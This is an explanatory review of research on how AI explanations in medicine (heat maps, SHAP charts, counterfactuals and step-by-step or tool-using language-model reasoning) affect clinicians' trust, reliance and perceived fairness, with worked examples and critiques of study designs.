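# AI Explanations in Healthcare: Clinicians' Trust, Perceived Fairness and the Effect of Step-by-Step Reasoning

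## What is an AI explanation in medicine, and how are trust and fairness measured?

An AI explanation in medicine is information that accompanies a computer's advice about a patient and should show why the software gave that advice. The software, called a clinical decision support system, offers a likely diagnosis, a risk estimate or a treatment and leaves the decision to the clinician. Many such systems run on neural networks, whose calculations involve millions of numbers that no reader can follow. Explainable AI (XAI) methods are meant to make up for this, for example by laying a heat map over a scan or listing the blood results that raised a risk score. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and often images, can write out an argument in prose.

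Supporters of XAI expect clinicians who can see the reasons for a system's advice to trust the system to the right degree and adopt it more readily. Researchers have only recently begun testing this widely with users. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found 82 studies in which people judged explanations from a working medical AI. All but two dated from 2019 or later, and the average study had about 35 participants. The studies differ in what they show users and how they define trust.

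### One patient, eight displays

A hypothetical 67-year-old woman is on a medical ward with a fever, a cough and a growing need for oxygen. A doctor who is not a radiologist opens her chest X-ray, which an AI system has classified as showing pneumonia.

The simplest display is a label with a confidence figure, such as "Pneumonia, 83%". If the system is well calibrated, about 83 of every 100 patients who receive that figure have the disease. Researchers disagree on whether this counts as an explanation. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, list confidence as one of five types of explanation. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, which reports an experiment with skin images, treats a prediction with its confidence level as the "no explanation" condition.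 Two papers that compare "explanation" with "no explanation" may therefore be comparing different things.

A saliency map is a heat map laid over the image to mark the regions with the most influence on the prediction, here perhaps a red patch over the lower right lung. Grad-CAM, a common way to compute one, measures how strongly the pneumonia score responds to each cell in a coarse grid of features inside the network, then stretches the result over the image. The map shows the doctor where to look but not what the model detected there, and a patch in the same place could accompany a label of collapsed lung or bleeding.

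SHAP suits numerical data better than images. It divides the difference between the model's average prediction and its prediction for this patient among the input features. Each feature's share is the change in the prediction when its value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose a second model works from the patient's chart, and its average prediction of pneumonia is 30%. Her C-reactive protein (a blood marker of inflammation) adds 22 percentage points, her temperature 18, her breathing rate 15 and her age 6, while a normal white cell count subtracts 8. The shares sum to 53, which brings the prediction to 83%. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Oncology* gives a cancer example, in which SHAP shows whether tumour size, age or a biomarker drove a prognosis. The shares explain only how the model calculated its prediction, so they don't show what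 would happen to the patient if someone lowered her C-reactive protein.

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) includes two related formats, in a study that showed nurses and physicians the output of a model that predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. A counterfactual explanation lists changes that would have altered the prediction. In the paper's example, a lower heart rate, slower breathing, less supplementary oxygen and a higher blood pressure would together have taken the patient out of the top 5% of risk. A rule-based explanation lists conditions that are enough to produce the prediction. In the example, these are lactate above 1.4, a breathing rate above 20, a heart rate above 92 and any oxygen beyond room air, each at specified hours. If these conditions hold, changes to the rest of the chart are unlikely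 to bring the patient out of the high-risk group.

Instead of listing features, an example-based explanation shows similar past cases, such as four earlier X-rays that the model places close to the patient's, each with its confirmed diagnosis. The doctor then has to work out how the X-rays are similar.

The last two formats come from language models. A ranked differential diagnosis would list pneumonia first, then perhaps fluid on the lungs, a collapsed lung segment, aspiration and a clot, each with a one-line justification. Doctors already use such lists, partly to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. A step-by-step explanation, which computer scientists call chain-of-thought, is an argument that leads to a diagnosis: three days of fever and cough point to infection; the X-ray shows a dense patch in the lower right zone; the heart is a normal size, which makes fluid overload less likely;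 so pneumonia is the best diagnosis.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, showed radiologists ranked lists, step-by-step texts and short answers, and found that the format affected their diagnoses. The short answers, which sometimes included a brief justification, averaged 63 words, compared with 209 for the ranked lists and 189 for the step-by-step texts. The advice also varied, because the researchers prompted GPT-4 separately for each format and its diagnosis was not always the same. Experiments with saliency maps can keep the advice constant. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, used one image classifier throughout and showed its advice alone, with a saliency map, with a written explanation or with both.

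Most of what researchers know about clinicians and explanations concerns the older formats. In the review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, 58 of the 82 studies used feature importance, a family that includes saliency maps and SHAP. SHAP was the most common single method, used in 17 studies. Only ten studies relied purely on text. Nearly all the studies used local explanations, which concern one patient's prediction, rather than global ones, which describe how the model behaves in general. The review's search dates from May 2024, so it largely predates research on explanations by LLMs.

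### Reasons computed afterwards and reasons written first

Saliency maps and SHAP values are post-hoc explanations. After the model makes its prediction, a separate procedure analyzes the trained model to produce the map or the SHAP values. This procedure cannot change the prediction.

An LLM generates text piece by piece, and each new piece depends on the text before it. Its reasoning can therefore affect its diagnosis if the prompt asks for the reasoning first, but not if the prompt asks for the diagnosis first. Even when the reasoning comes first, the model may not have used it, so researchers test this separately.

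Kayser and colleagues classify their written explanations as "self-explaining" because the same model produces both the prediction and the text. This label can mislead, because the model first chose a finding, such as pneumonia, and then generated a text to go with it.

### Trust, reliance and acceptance

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) use a definition of trust from automation research, the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is usually measured with a questionnaire. Küper and colleagues asked 223 dermatologists to rate their agreement with five statements, such as "I believe in the system", on a five-point scale.

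Other researchers measure trust differently. Brown and colleagues had clinicians rate whether an explanation had increased their trust, which measures a perceived change in trust rather than its level. Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed ten studies, all of which measured trust as a judgment of the system's clarity and competence. Two also looked at trust as a feeling that grows out of past experience, and one used radiologists' confidence scores as a stand-in for trust.

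Reliance is what the clinician does with the AI's advice. The simplest measure, which Spitzer and colleagues call adherence, is the share of cases in which the clinician's decision matches the AI's. But this counts a doctor who would have diagnosed pneumonia anyway as having followed the AI. To avoid this problem, many experiments ask for a decision before and after the advice and count how often people switch. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found this two-step design in 20 of 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. Twenty of the 22 also used lay people or other novices, so the methods come mostly from outside the clinic.

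Where the judgment is a number, researchers can measure how far it moves. The weight of advice is the shift towards the advice divided by the initial distance from it:

weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) / (advice − initial judgment)

In the study by Küper and colleagues, dermatologists rated skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). If a dermatologist starts at 70, sees that the AI's rating is 83 and moves to 75, the weight of advice is the shift (5) divided by the initial distance (13), or 0.38. A value of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and 1 means the clinician adopted it in full. Clinicians in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* gave an average weight of 0.44 to an algorithm's estimate and 0.31 to another clinician's.

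The formula cannot be used when the first judgment equals the advice, because the distance between them is zero. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) dropped 72 of 1,888 ratings for this reason in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*. Averages can also hide two kinds of behaviour. The physicians in that experiment, who estimated the survival chances of critically ill patients, had a median weight of 0.33, but in 30% of cases they did not change their estimate, and in the others they typically moved it halfway to the advice.

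The same experiment shows why trust and reliance need separate measures. Laxar and colleagues gave 32 physicians advice through two interfaces, one of which added a chart of influential factors. The physicians later rated their trust in the interface with the chart at a median of 7 out of 10, and in the other at 4. The weight they had put on the advice was 0.31 with the explanation and 0.35 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The physicians rated their trust from memory at least seven months after the sessions, so the ratings may partly reflect how much trust they thought a system with explanations deserved. Physicians who reported more trust in the software overall tended to follow it more, but among the dermatologists that Küper and colleagues studied, self-reported trust accounted for only 5.8% of the variation in reliance.

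Acceptance covers both clinicians' willingness to use a system and their actual use of it in care. Researchers measure willingness by asking clinicians whether they intend to use the system, and measure use from records of how often they open it. Acceptance can differ from both trust and reliance. For example, a hospital may require a sceptical doctor to use a system, and a doctor who likes the system may not open it on a busy night.

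Research has focused heavily on attitudes. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues list 29 studies that measured trust, 15 that measured intention to use and two that measured reliance.

### Following the right advice

Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence or one's own judgment, can lead to over-reliance.

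Experiments that record the clinician's decision both before and after the AI's advice allow two finer measures. Relative AI reliance is how often clinicians switch to the correct answer when they were at first wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their answer when they were at first right and the AI was wrong. The dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues switched to the correct answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%) and kept their correct answer in 487 of 569 (86%). They were therefore more likely to give up a correct answer after wrong advice (14%) than to correct a wrong answer after right advice (10%).

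Those percentages depend on the cutoff for a correct answer. For a malignant lesion, Küper and colleagues counted only slider positions above 60 as correct. A dermatologist who moved from 20 to 55 after seeing advice at 80 was therefore counted as wrong, despite moving more than halfway toward the advice (a weight of advice of 0.58).

Greater reliance on an AI can be mistaken for better judgment. In an invented example, an AI gives advice on 100 cases and is right in 80. Without explanations, a clinician follows 80% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. With explanations, the clinician follows 90% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice.

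| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed, of 80 cases | 64 (80%) | 72 (90%) |
| Wrong advice followed, of 20 cases | 8 (40%) | 10 (50%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 40 points | 40 points |
| Right advice followed plus wrong advice overridden | 76 | 82 |

The clinician now handles 82 cases appropriately instead of 76, and a paper could fairly report an improvement. Yet the gap between the two rates has not moved. The explanations made her ten points likelier to follow any advice, good or bad, and she came out ahead because most of the advice was good. Give her an AI that is right in only 40 of 100 cases, keep the same four percentages, and the number of cases she handles appropriately falls from 68 to 66. With an AI that is right half the time, the explanations make no difference to the total. (The gap in percentage points is the plainest yardstick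 of discrimination, though not the only one. Statistical models often compare odds, and on that scale the same figures would show some improvement, so it matters which one a paper uses.)

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice that draws on several kinds of data. Adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, the experiment found no evidence that the effect of explanations on whether participants followed advice depended on whether the advice was right. In one of the comparisons, participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is no detectable change.

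### Convincing, faithful and true

Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), separated two properties of explanations that people often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to its reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's answer. A third property, explanation correctness, is whether the clinical statements in the explanation are true. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition that distinguishes correctness from faithfulness, since a sound argument for the right answer may not describe how the model reached it.

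The model that read the X-ray of the woman with the fever might have learned from a hospital where the sickest patients were X-rayed in bed with a portable machine. It might then have labelled her image pneumonia mainly because of the marker such machines leave in the corner. If so, the written explanation, which describes a dense patch in her lower right lung, is still correct because the patch is there, and any doctor would find it plausible. But it is unfaithful, because the patch played little part in the prediction. A heat map centred on the corner of the image would be faithful. The doctor would find it absurd, which would be useful because it would alert her to the model's reliance on the marker.

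Researchers measure the three properties in different ways. For plausibility, they ask readers whether an explanation convinces them. For correctness, they need experts to check its statements against the case. Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists rate each explanation from 1 to 7, and an explanation could score badly even when the diagnosis was right. For faithfulness, they have to experiment on the model, for instance by altering the input to see whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. A doctor can judge whether an explanation is convincing and, with enough knowledge and time, whether it is true, but she can't tell from reading it whether it is faithful.

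Training can make explanations more plausible without making them more faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg note that a text generator trained on explanations people wrote learns to sound like a person explaining, with no guarantee that its text reflects the model's decision. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst case. The chest X-ray model of Kayser and colleagues learned its explanations from sentences in real radiology reports, so its text had the phrasing and degrees of certainty that radiologists use.

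### Perceived fairness and performance disparity

Perceived fairness is a person's judgment that a system or its procedure treats people justly. Researchers measure it much as they measure trust, by asking patients or clinicians how far they agree with statements about equal treatment. These questionnaires do not measure whether the system is actually fair. People judge procedures as well as outcomes, and a patient may accept a low place on a waiting list because someone explained the reasons. An explanation can therefore raise perceived fairness without changing any decision.

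Performance disparity is a measured difference in accuracy between groups of patients, for instance by skin tone. Measuring it requires a set of cases with known diagnoses, a record of each patient's group and a choice of which errors to count. That choice can determine whether a disparity appears. Suppose researchers test a skin-cancer system on 100 patients with light skin and 100 with dark skin, with 20 melanomas in each group. The system makes ten errors in each group, so its accuracy is 90% in both and there is no disparity in accuracy. But if the ten errors among light-skinned patients are all false alarms and the ten among dark-skinned patients are all missed melanomas, the system finds every melanoma in the first group and only half of them in the second. An explanation of a single case might show that skin tone influenced the prediction, but measuring the gap requires comparing the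 results of many patients by group.

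## Do explanations, and step-by-step reasoning in particular, raise clinicians' trust?

Most studies that have asked clinicians report that explanations raise trust in medical AI, but the evidence is weaker than that count suggests. Rosenbacke and colleagues screened 778 articles in March 2023 and found ten that measured the effect. Explanations increased trust in five, raised or lowered it depending on their form in two, and had no effect in two. The remaining study reached no conclusion. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 medical imaging studies published up to November 2025. Of the 33 that measured trust or confidence directly, 24 reported an increase, seven had mixed results, one found no effect and one found a decrease.

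### What the tallies leave out

A tally of the ten studies in the earlier review gives each one equal weight, whatever its size or design. Martínez-Agüero and colleagues (2022), whose study counts towards "increased trust", did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how they measured trust. Gaube and colleagues (2023), whose study counts towards "no effect", showed 223 physicians X-rays with and without annotations. The study with the largest sample, by Liu and colleagues (2022), surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who considered an AI's results more explainable were also more inclined to trust and use it. This is a correlation between two opinions, and the effect could run the other way, since physicians who already trust a system may judge it to be clearer.

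The imaging studies were mostly small, with a median of ten clinicians. Suppose ten clinicians each rate a system once with explanations and once without. A standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if explanations shift trust by about one standard deviation, which is a very large effect. If the true shift were 0.4 standard deviations, about one such experiment in five would detect it. Yet 73% of the imaging studies that measured trust reported an increase. Explanations may have a very large effect, researchers may publish favourable results more readily, or some of the reported increases may not come from a comparison at all.

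Ud Din and colleagues counted 20 studies, out of 51, that had clinicians judge explanations without any comparison condition. One survey of 97 clinicians found high trust ratings for Grad-CAM heat maps, but without ratings of the same system with no heat maps, it cannot show that they raised trust. The largest study in the review had a stronger design, randomly assigning 118 people to one of three kinds of explanation and measuring trust with a validated questionnaire. Counterfactual images, which alter a picture until the model changes its answer, produced more trust than two kinds of heat map. But all three groups saw explanations, so the study cannot show whether explanations raise trust compared with none, and its participants were not medical experts.

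Studies also measure "trust" with very different questions. Items that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues collected from healthcare studies include "Do you trust the AI assistance?", which asks about the system, and "Does the explanation provided add toward your trust of model predictions?", which is a leading question. Another asks whether the system was confusing. The imaging review accepted ratings of an explanation's plausibility as a measure of trust, although a radiologist can find a heat map convincing and still decline to rely on the software behind it. Kayser and colleagues more usefully asked participants what percentage of the time they thought the AI was right. Researchers can check that answer against how often the AI was actually right, whereas a trust rating of 4 out of 5 has no true value to compare it with.

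For the same reason, more trust is not always better. The only drop in trust in the imaging review was among radiologists reading prostate MRI scans, because the heat maps marked the wrong places. If the maps reflected what the model was using, the radiologists had good reason to doubt it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that none of the ten studies they reviewed tried to determine how much trust was appropriate.

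Some explanations fail to change trust because clinicians don't read them. Naiseh and colleagues (2021) held interviews and think-aloud sessions with physicians and pharmacists who prescribe cancer drugs. Some participants skipped explanations that slowed them down or that they considered redundant, too complex or irrelevant to the case. Others read explanations only to confirm what they already thought. Across the ten studies, trust rose most when explanations were clear, short and relevant to clinical practice, while complex or contradictory explanations could lower it.

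### Adding more explanation

Experiments that vary the explanation while clinicians do the same task avoid several of these problems. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) recruited 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They worked through six short cases with each of three displays: the AI's result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, and the result with a SHAP chart and a clinical explanation. The researchers varied the order of the displays. The clinicians made a decision before and after seeing the advice.

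Clinicians accepted the advice most when it came with the clinical explanation. The paper calls this outcome "acceptance", but it measures reliance. Clinicians who gave higher scores for trust, satisfaction and usability tended to accept the advice more.

The result fits the limits of what SHAP shows a doctor. For the woman with the fever, a SHAP chart would show that C-reactive protein added 22 percentage points to the predicted probability of pneumonia. A clinical explanation would add that a raised inflammatory marker, a fever and fast breathing together suggest an infection, which is how a doctor would put it to a colleague. The doctor can check that statement against her own knowledge, but she can't check the 22 points that way because they describe the model's arithmetic. However, the clinical text can also persuade her to accept the advice without teaching her anything more about how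 the model works, which does harm if the advice is wrong.

In one experiment, more detail about the model's output had no such effect. This was the only result that the imaging review counted as "no effect" on trust. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) reports the experiment, in which 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, classified breast images as healthy, benign tumour or malignant tumour. They first read ten images without help, then ten at each of four levels of AI support, always in the same order. The first level gave only a label. The second added a probability for each of the three diagnoses, the third added the estimated location of the tumour, and the fourth divided that location into areas of high and low confidence. After each image, the clinicians used a slider to rate how much they trusted the suggestion.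 The AI was 81% accurate on the dataset its training images came from.

The table gives the averages estimated by the statistical model that Rezaeian and colleagues fitted. The first three columns use five-point scales.

| Level of AI support | Trust | Perceived accuracy of the AI | Ease of understanding | Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 3.03 | 3.04 | 3.18 | 73.6% |
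| Label and probabilities | 2.98 | 2.72 | 2.89 | 74.1% |
| Also tumour location | 3.09 | 3.00 | 3.07 | 66.3% |
| Also confidence areas | 2.89 | 2.79 | 2.72 | 66.8% |

None of the differences in trust was statistically significant. However, the clinicians found the fullest display harder to understand than the bare label and took longer to use it. They also thought the AI was less accurate when it gave probabilities, perhaps because a figure such as 60% makes its uncertainty visible. Their own accuracy was about seven percentage points lower at the two levels that showed the tumour's location, but still higher than without AI.

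Everyone saw the levels in the same order, so fatigue could explain part of that fall. It would not explain why trust stayed flat, unless it cancelled out a rise. The sample may be too small to rule out a modest effect, but there was no sign that trust grows as the display gets richer.

Before the experiment, the clinicians rated their trust in AI systems for radiology or oncology in general. Compared with that baseline, trust was 0.89 points higher with the bare label and 0.94 points higher at the third level, where the AI marked the tumour's location. Testing only the third level, with a questionnaire before and after, might have made it seem that explanations raise trust by almost a full point. Either trying out the system raised trust, or people answer a question about a tool in front of them differently from a question about AI in general.

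Clinicians largely reported trusting a suggestion when they agreed with it, with a correlation of 0.85 between trust and agreement. If trust ratings mostly reflect whether the AI reached the clinician's own diagnosis, an explanation can do little to change them unless it changes that diagnosis. Age, gender and years of experience made no significant difference to trust, even though men and older clinicians reported knowing more about AI.

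### Explainability against accuracy

Researchers can also ask clinicians to rate vignettes (short descriptions of hypothetical AI systems), then use the ratings to estimate how much each feature affects trust. In an invented example, explainability has an estimated effect of 0.60 and the system's stated accuracy has an effect of 0.10. This result would look alarming because it suggests that clinicians would trust an explainable system over a more accurate one.

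The range of accuracies in the vignettes could produce much of that gap. Each estimate measures the effect of moving between the options that respondents saw. Explainability can vary across its whole range, from a system that gives reasons to one that gives none. If accuracy varies only from 90% to 95%, every system is good enough to consider, and the difference gives respondents little reason to change their rating. If that five-point difference moves trust by 0.10 and the effect is proportional, a thirty-point difference would move it by 0.60, as much as explainability. A drop from 95% to 65% might have an even larger effect, since many clinicians would refuse to use a system that is wrong in a third of cases. The estimates can therefore rank the contrasts in the vignettes, but they can't show that explainability matters six times as much as accuracy in general.

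A second difficulty is that a vignette can describe a system as explainable without showing an explanation, so the respondent imagines a good one. The clinicians in the breast-imaging experiment had to work with real explanations.

In *Towards HCXAI*, by Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, healthcare professionals in Spain ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in trust. They still wanted explanations, but more as a tool for their own work than as a reason to trust the system. The researchers interviewed six professionals and gave a questionnaire to 41. The participants were volunteers from Navarra, so people with an interest in AI may be over-represented.

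Clinical validation means evidence that a system works on patients, not just an accuracy figure in a description. But a questionnaire about priorities also has a weakness, because respondents can easily give the answer that a responsible professional ought to give.

### Does visible reasoning earn more trust?

Step-by-step text might affect trust differently from a heat map or a chart because it resembles a colleague's argument. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that readers may take displayed reasoning as a sign of a mind that understands the case, credit the model with superior knowledge and defer to it. The paper defines cognitive deference as giving an AI's recommendation more weight than one's own assessment. Deference can be sensible if the recommendation is good and the clinician has good reason to accept it. The paper therefore treats deference as a response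 that depends on the user and the task.

A clean test would show clinicians the same answer from the same model, with its reasoning for some and without it for others. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) used a similar design, but it tested a different kind of text and describes its participants only as end-users, so its results may not carry over to clinicians. Participants saw visual explanations of AI decisions, either alone or with a written explanation by a language model. Trust was 0.39 standard deviations higher with the written explanation. Participants who felt they understood the decision better also tended to trust the AI more. However, the experiment measured only perceived understanding, and the paper notes that this association does not establish that understanding caused the trust.

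Evidence from clinicians is less direct. In the radiology trial by Spitzer and colleagues, participants found step-by-step texts, ranked lists and short answers similarly helpful. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study of 30 healthcare professionals in which conversation with a system helped them understand its assessments more clearly, and links to evidence helped them match their trust to its reliability. The same paper warns that fluent answers may persuade people to rely too much on a system, and recommends that researchers measure accuracy alongside trust.

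### Reasoning with tools

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with agentic reasoning, in which the model also uses tools. It can search the literature, run a clinical calculator or analyze part of an image, and the user can see these steps. The idea is that physicians have more reason to trust an argument if they can check the guideline it cites.

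Yan and colleagues started with 4,460 cases from medical examinations, textbooks and collections of clinical images. They kept 315 that had a single correct answer and that nobody could solve without the image. Half required a diagnosis, and the rest a treatment or a laboratory test. In June 2025 they gave each case to three systems: OpenAI's o3 with its tools, o3 with its tools switched off, and GPT-4o, an older model that answered directly. They chose o3 because newer models no longer showed users which tools they had called. Each system could give up to five answers.

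Three physicians from separate US institutions judged the systems without knowing which was which. They first compared the reasoning of the two versions of o3 on whether it was logically coherent, rested on the facts of the case and made clear how the model had reached its decision. They then said which model's competence they were willing to trust, with the option of rejecting both. They preferred the reasoning produced with tools in 265 of the 315 cases (84.1%), with the highest share for treatment (89.6%) and the lowest for diagnosis (79.1%).

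One comparison involved a 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma who had had palpitations for an hour and had a regular pulse of 194 beats per minute. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, the standard first drug for this rhythm. With tools, it also started with adenosine, but then took her asthma into account, searched the guidelines and found that adenosine can dangerously narrow the airways in such patients. It changed its recommendation to verapamil, the correct answer, and cited the guideline.

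Yan and colleagues reviewed the physicians' notes and the records of tool use to find out what had earned the physicians' trust. In 119 of the 265 preferred cases, the main reason was that the model cited literature or guidelines. In 69 cases it was that the model pointed to the relevant part of an image, in 66 that it corrected itself, and in 11 that it used a calculator.

The reasons for rejection show that longer reasoning can also reduce trust. In 21 of the 50 cases where the physicians did not accept the model's reasoning with tools, the model had repeatedly searched and criticized itself without getting closer to an answer. In 15, it had found relevant evidence but misapplied it. In most of the others, it had misread the image.

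The physicians also ranked the three systems' final decisions by how willing they would be to adopt them. They put o3 with tools first in 48.9% of cases, o3 without tools in 32.1% and GPT-4o in 19.0%. Approval of the reasoning and of the decision usually went together. The physicians ranked the decision of o3 with tools first 57.7% of the time when they preferred its reasoning, and in one case out of 50 when they rejected that reasoning.

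### Trust in wrong answers

The model with tools was right in only 34.9% of cases, even though a second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, marked an answer as right if the correct option appeared anywhere in the output. Yan and colleagues counted a wrong answer in first place as over-reliance, and a right answer in second or third place as aversion. The counts below are estimated from their percentages.

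| | Right answers | Ranked first when right | Wrong answers | Ranked first when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 with tools | 110 | 105 (95%) | 205 | 49 (24%) |
| o3 without tools | 70 | 33 (47%) | 245 | 67 (27%) |

The physicians were clearly responding to more than the display, because they ranked the model with tools first in nearly all the cases it got right but in about a quarter of those it got wrong.

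Yan and colleagues conclude that tools reduce both over-reliance and aversion, but much of the difference could come from the ranking itself, because only one system can come first. If both versions of o3 give the right answer and the physician prefers the one with tools, the other counts as a case of aversion, even though the physician may have been willing to follow it. The rule also affects over-reliance, because one system must come first even when all three are wrong. The two versions of o3 took first place with a wrong answer in 116 of the 315 cases, and in some of these the physician may have had no right answer to choose. The 23.9% figure for over-reliance is therefore not the share of wrong advice that physicians would follow in practice, which could be lower or higher.

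The physicians' judgments of the reasoning are more concerning. They preferred the reasoning with tools in 265 cases, but with tools the model answered only 110 cases correctly. They therefore preferred its reasoning in at least 155 cases where its answer was wrong, which is at least three-quarters of all its wrong answers. They may sometimes have preferred an argument only because the other was worse, but they could have rejected both and seldom did.

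The experiment cannot separate the effect of visible tools from the effect of better answers. Based on the same percentages, the model was right in 110 cases with tools and in about 70 without. In the asthma case, a physician might prefer the first argument because it shows a guideline search, or because it ends with a drug that won't harm the patient. GPT-4o's last place doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning either, because GPT-4o is a different model from o3 and also lacked reasoning. Physicians never saw the same answer both with and without its steps.

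The trial has other limits. It had only three raters and one set of judgments for each case, so the results may reflect three people's tastes. The models' names were hidden, but a physician could still recognize a literature search at once. Yan and colleagues call the rankings "behavioral trust", but the physicians only stated which answer they would be willing to adopt, without treating anyone or changing a decision of their own.

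### What physicians value in an argument

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *"Do I Trust the AI?" Towards Trustworthy AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, compared physicians' opinions of language models with the models' scores on a standard test. They wrote nine cases in specialties such as cardiology, neurology and orthopaedics. Six language models worked through every case, as did three physicians per case: a senior specialist, a junior specialist and a doctor from another field. Each had to question a simulated patient, ask for test results, give a diagnosis with reasons and propose a treatment. The researchers then edited the answers into a uniform style to make it harder to tell models from people.

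Another 37 physicians evaluated the results. Each reviewed at least one group of three cases, ranked the nine analyses of each case and scored them from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. They could read the whole exchange with the patient, so the study tested visible clinical reasoning in a broad sense, including the choice of questions.

The models Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 most often ranked highest. Senior specialists came just behind them, junior specialists were level with the mid-ranked models, and doctors working outside their own specialty came last. The raters agreed moderately well, scoring from 0.39 to 0.67 depending on the case, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

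Before the main evaluation, Xu and colleagues interviewed 11 other physicians about what makes a good analysis, and these physicians put the diagnosis first. One said that even the clearest line of questioning is no help if the diagnosis is wrong. The rankings in the main evaluation suggest different priorities. In a statistical model that predicted each analysis's rank from its seven scores, the coefficients (ignoring sign) were 0.58 for clinical acceptability, meaning whether the analysis would be safe and workable in practice, 0.44 for the logic of the questions, 0.36 for diagnostic accuracy and 0.33 for the soundness of the reasoning. Completeness of the diagnosis had the least influence, followed by the two treatment scores.

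The qualities overlap too heavily for these numbers to prove that physicians care more about good questions than about the right answer. In the preliminary evaluation, scores for diagnostic accuracy and sound reasoning had a correlation of 0.76, which makes their effects hard to separate. Clinical acceptability is close to an overall verdict, so it should predict the overall ranking. But all seven qualities contributed independently, which suggests that a correct diagnosis alone doesn't fully win physicians over.

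Their comments suggest the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly diagnosed a rare neurological case that most of the doctors and models got wrong, but its reasoning was incoherent and did not support its conclusion. In another case, a model diagnosed tuberculosis without asking for the tests that would confirm it. One rater objected to advice to give a large volume of fluid to a patient with heart failure and a kidney injury. Fluid might be the textbook treatment for the kidneys, but a weak heart could not cope with that much.

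Xu and colleagues combined the seven scores into a single measure of perceived capability and compared it with each model's accuracy on DiagnosisArena, a set of diagnostic problems based on real cases. More accurate models generally received higher ratings. The gains in ratings seemed to shrink among the most accurate models, but a flexible curve fitted to six points is weak evidence for the shape of the relationship. To find which qualities made the physicians' ranking differ from the benchmark's, the researchers shuffled the scores for one quality at a time and checked whether the two rankings became more similar. They did so most often when the shuffled scores were for clinical acceptability or the logic of the questions, which a test of the final diagnosis does not measure.

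Physicians who read a model's reasoning seemed able to judge fairly well how capable it was, but the screen also showed them the reference diagnosis and treatment next to each analysis. This gave them a large advantage over a doctor on a ward, because they knew when a persuasive argument had reached the wrong conclusion. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, physicians judged the arguments without knowing which systems had produced them, and most of the arguments they preferred led to wrong answers.

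## Does an AI that explains itself seem fairer, and do explanations expose a biased one?

Explanations sometimes make an AI system seem fairer to lay people, but it is unknown whether they have the same effect on clinicians. In a trial with 457 hospital clinicians, explanations did little to protect them from a biased model, even when the explanations highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease.

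### Why stated reasons might make a decision seem fair

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, describe four kinds of justice that psychologists distinguish. Procedural justice concerns the process and logic behind a decision, and distributive justice concerns who gets what. Interactional justice is about treating people with respect, and informational justice is about giving them honest and thorough explanations.

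People use explanations to judge how a decision was made, and if that process seems fair to them, they are more likely to accept the outcome as fair too. Suppose a hospital's software puts a patient six weeks down the waiting list for a scan. If the hospital tells her that the software ranks patients by how severe their symptoms are, she can judge whether that is a good criterion and whether the hospital applied it properly to her. She can also dispute the result, for example if her symptoms have got worse since the referral.

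The chance to dispute a decision seems to matter in its own right. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) cites research in which people saw a procedure as fairer when they had a legitimate way to contest the decision. In one experiment where a group had to divide something, people also considered the outcome fairer if they could correct or appeal it. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) argues that an explanation may not give people a voice if they have no way to contest the decision.

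Explanations can also lower perceived fairness, because they help people judge a procedure and people may judge it unfavourably. A patient might do so on learning that the software ranks people by how much the hospital has spent on them before. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the experiments and found results in both directions. In one study, explanations that helped people see how a system had shared things out lowered perceived fairness when the split was unequal and raised it when the split was equal.

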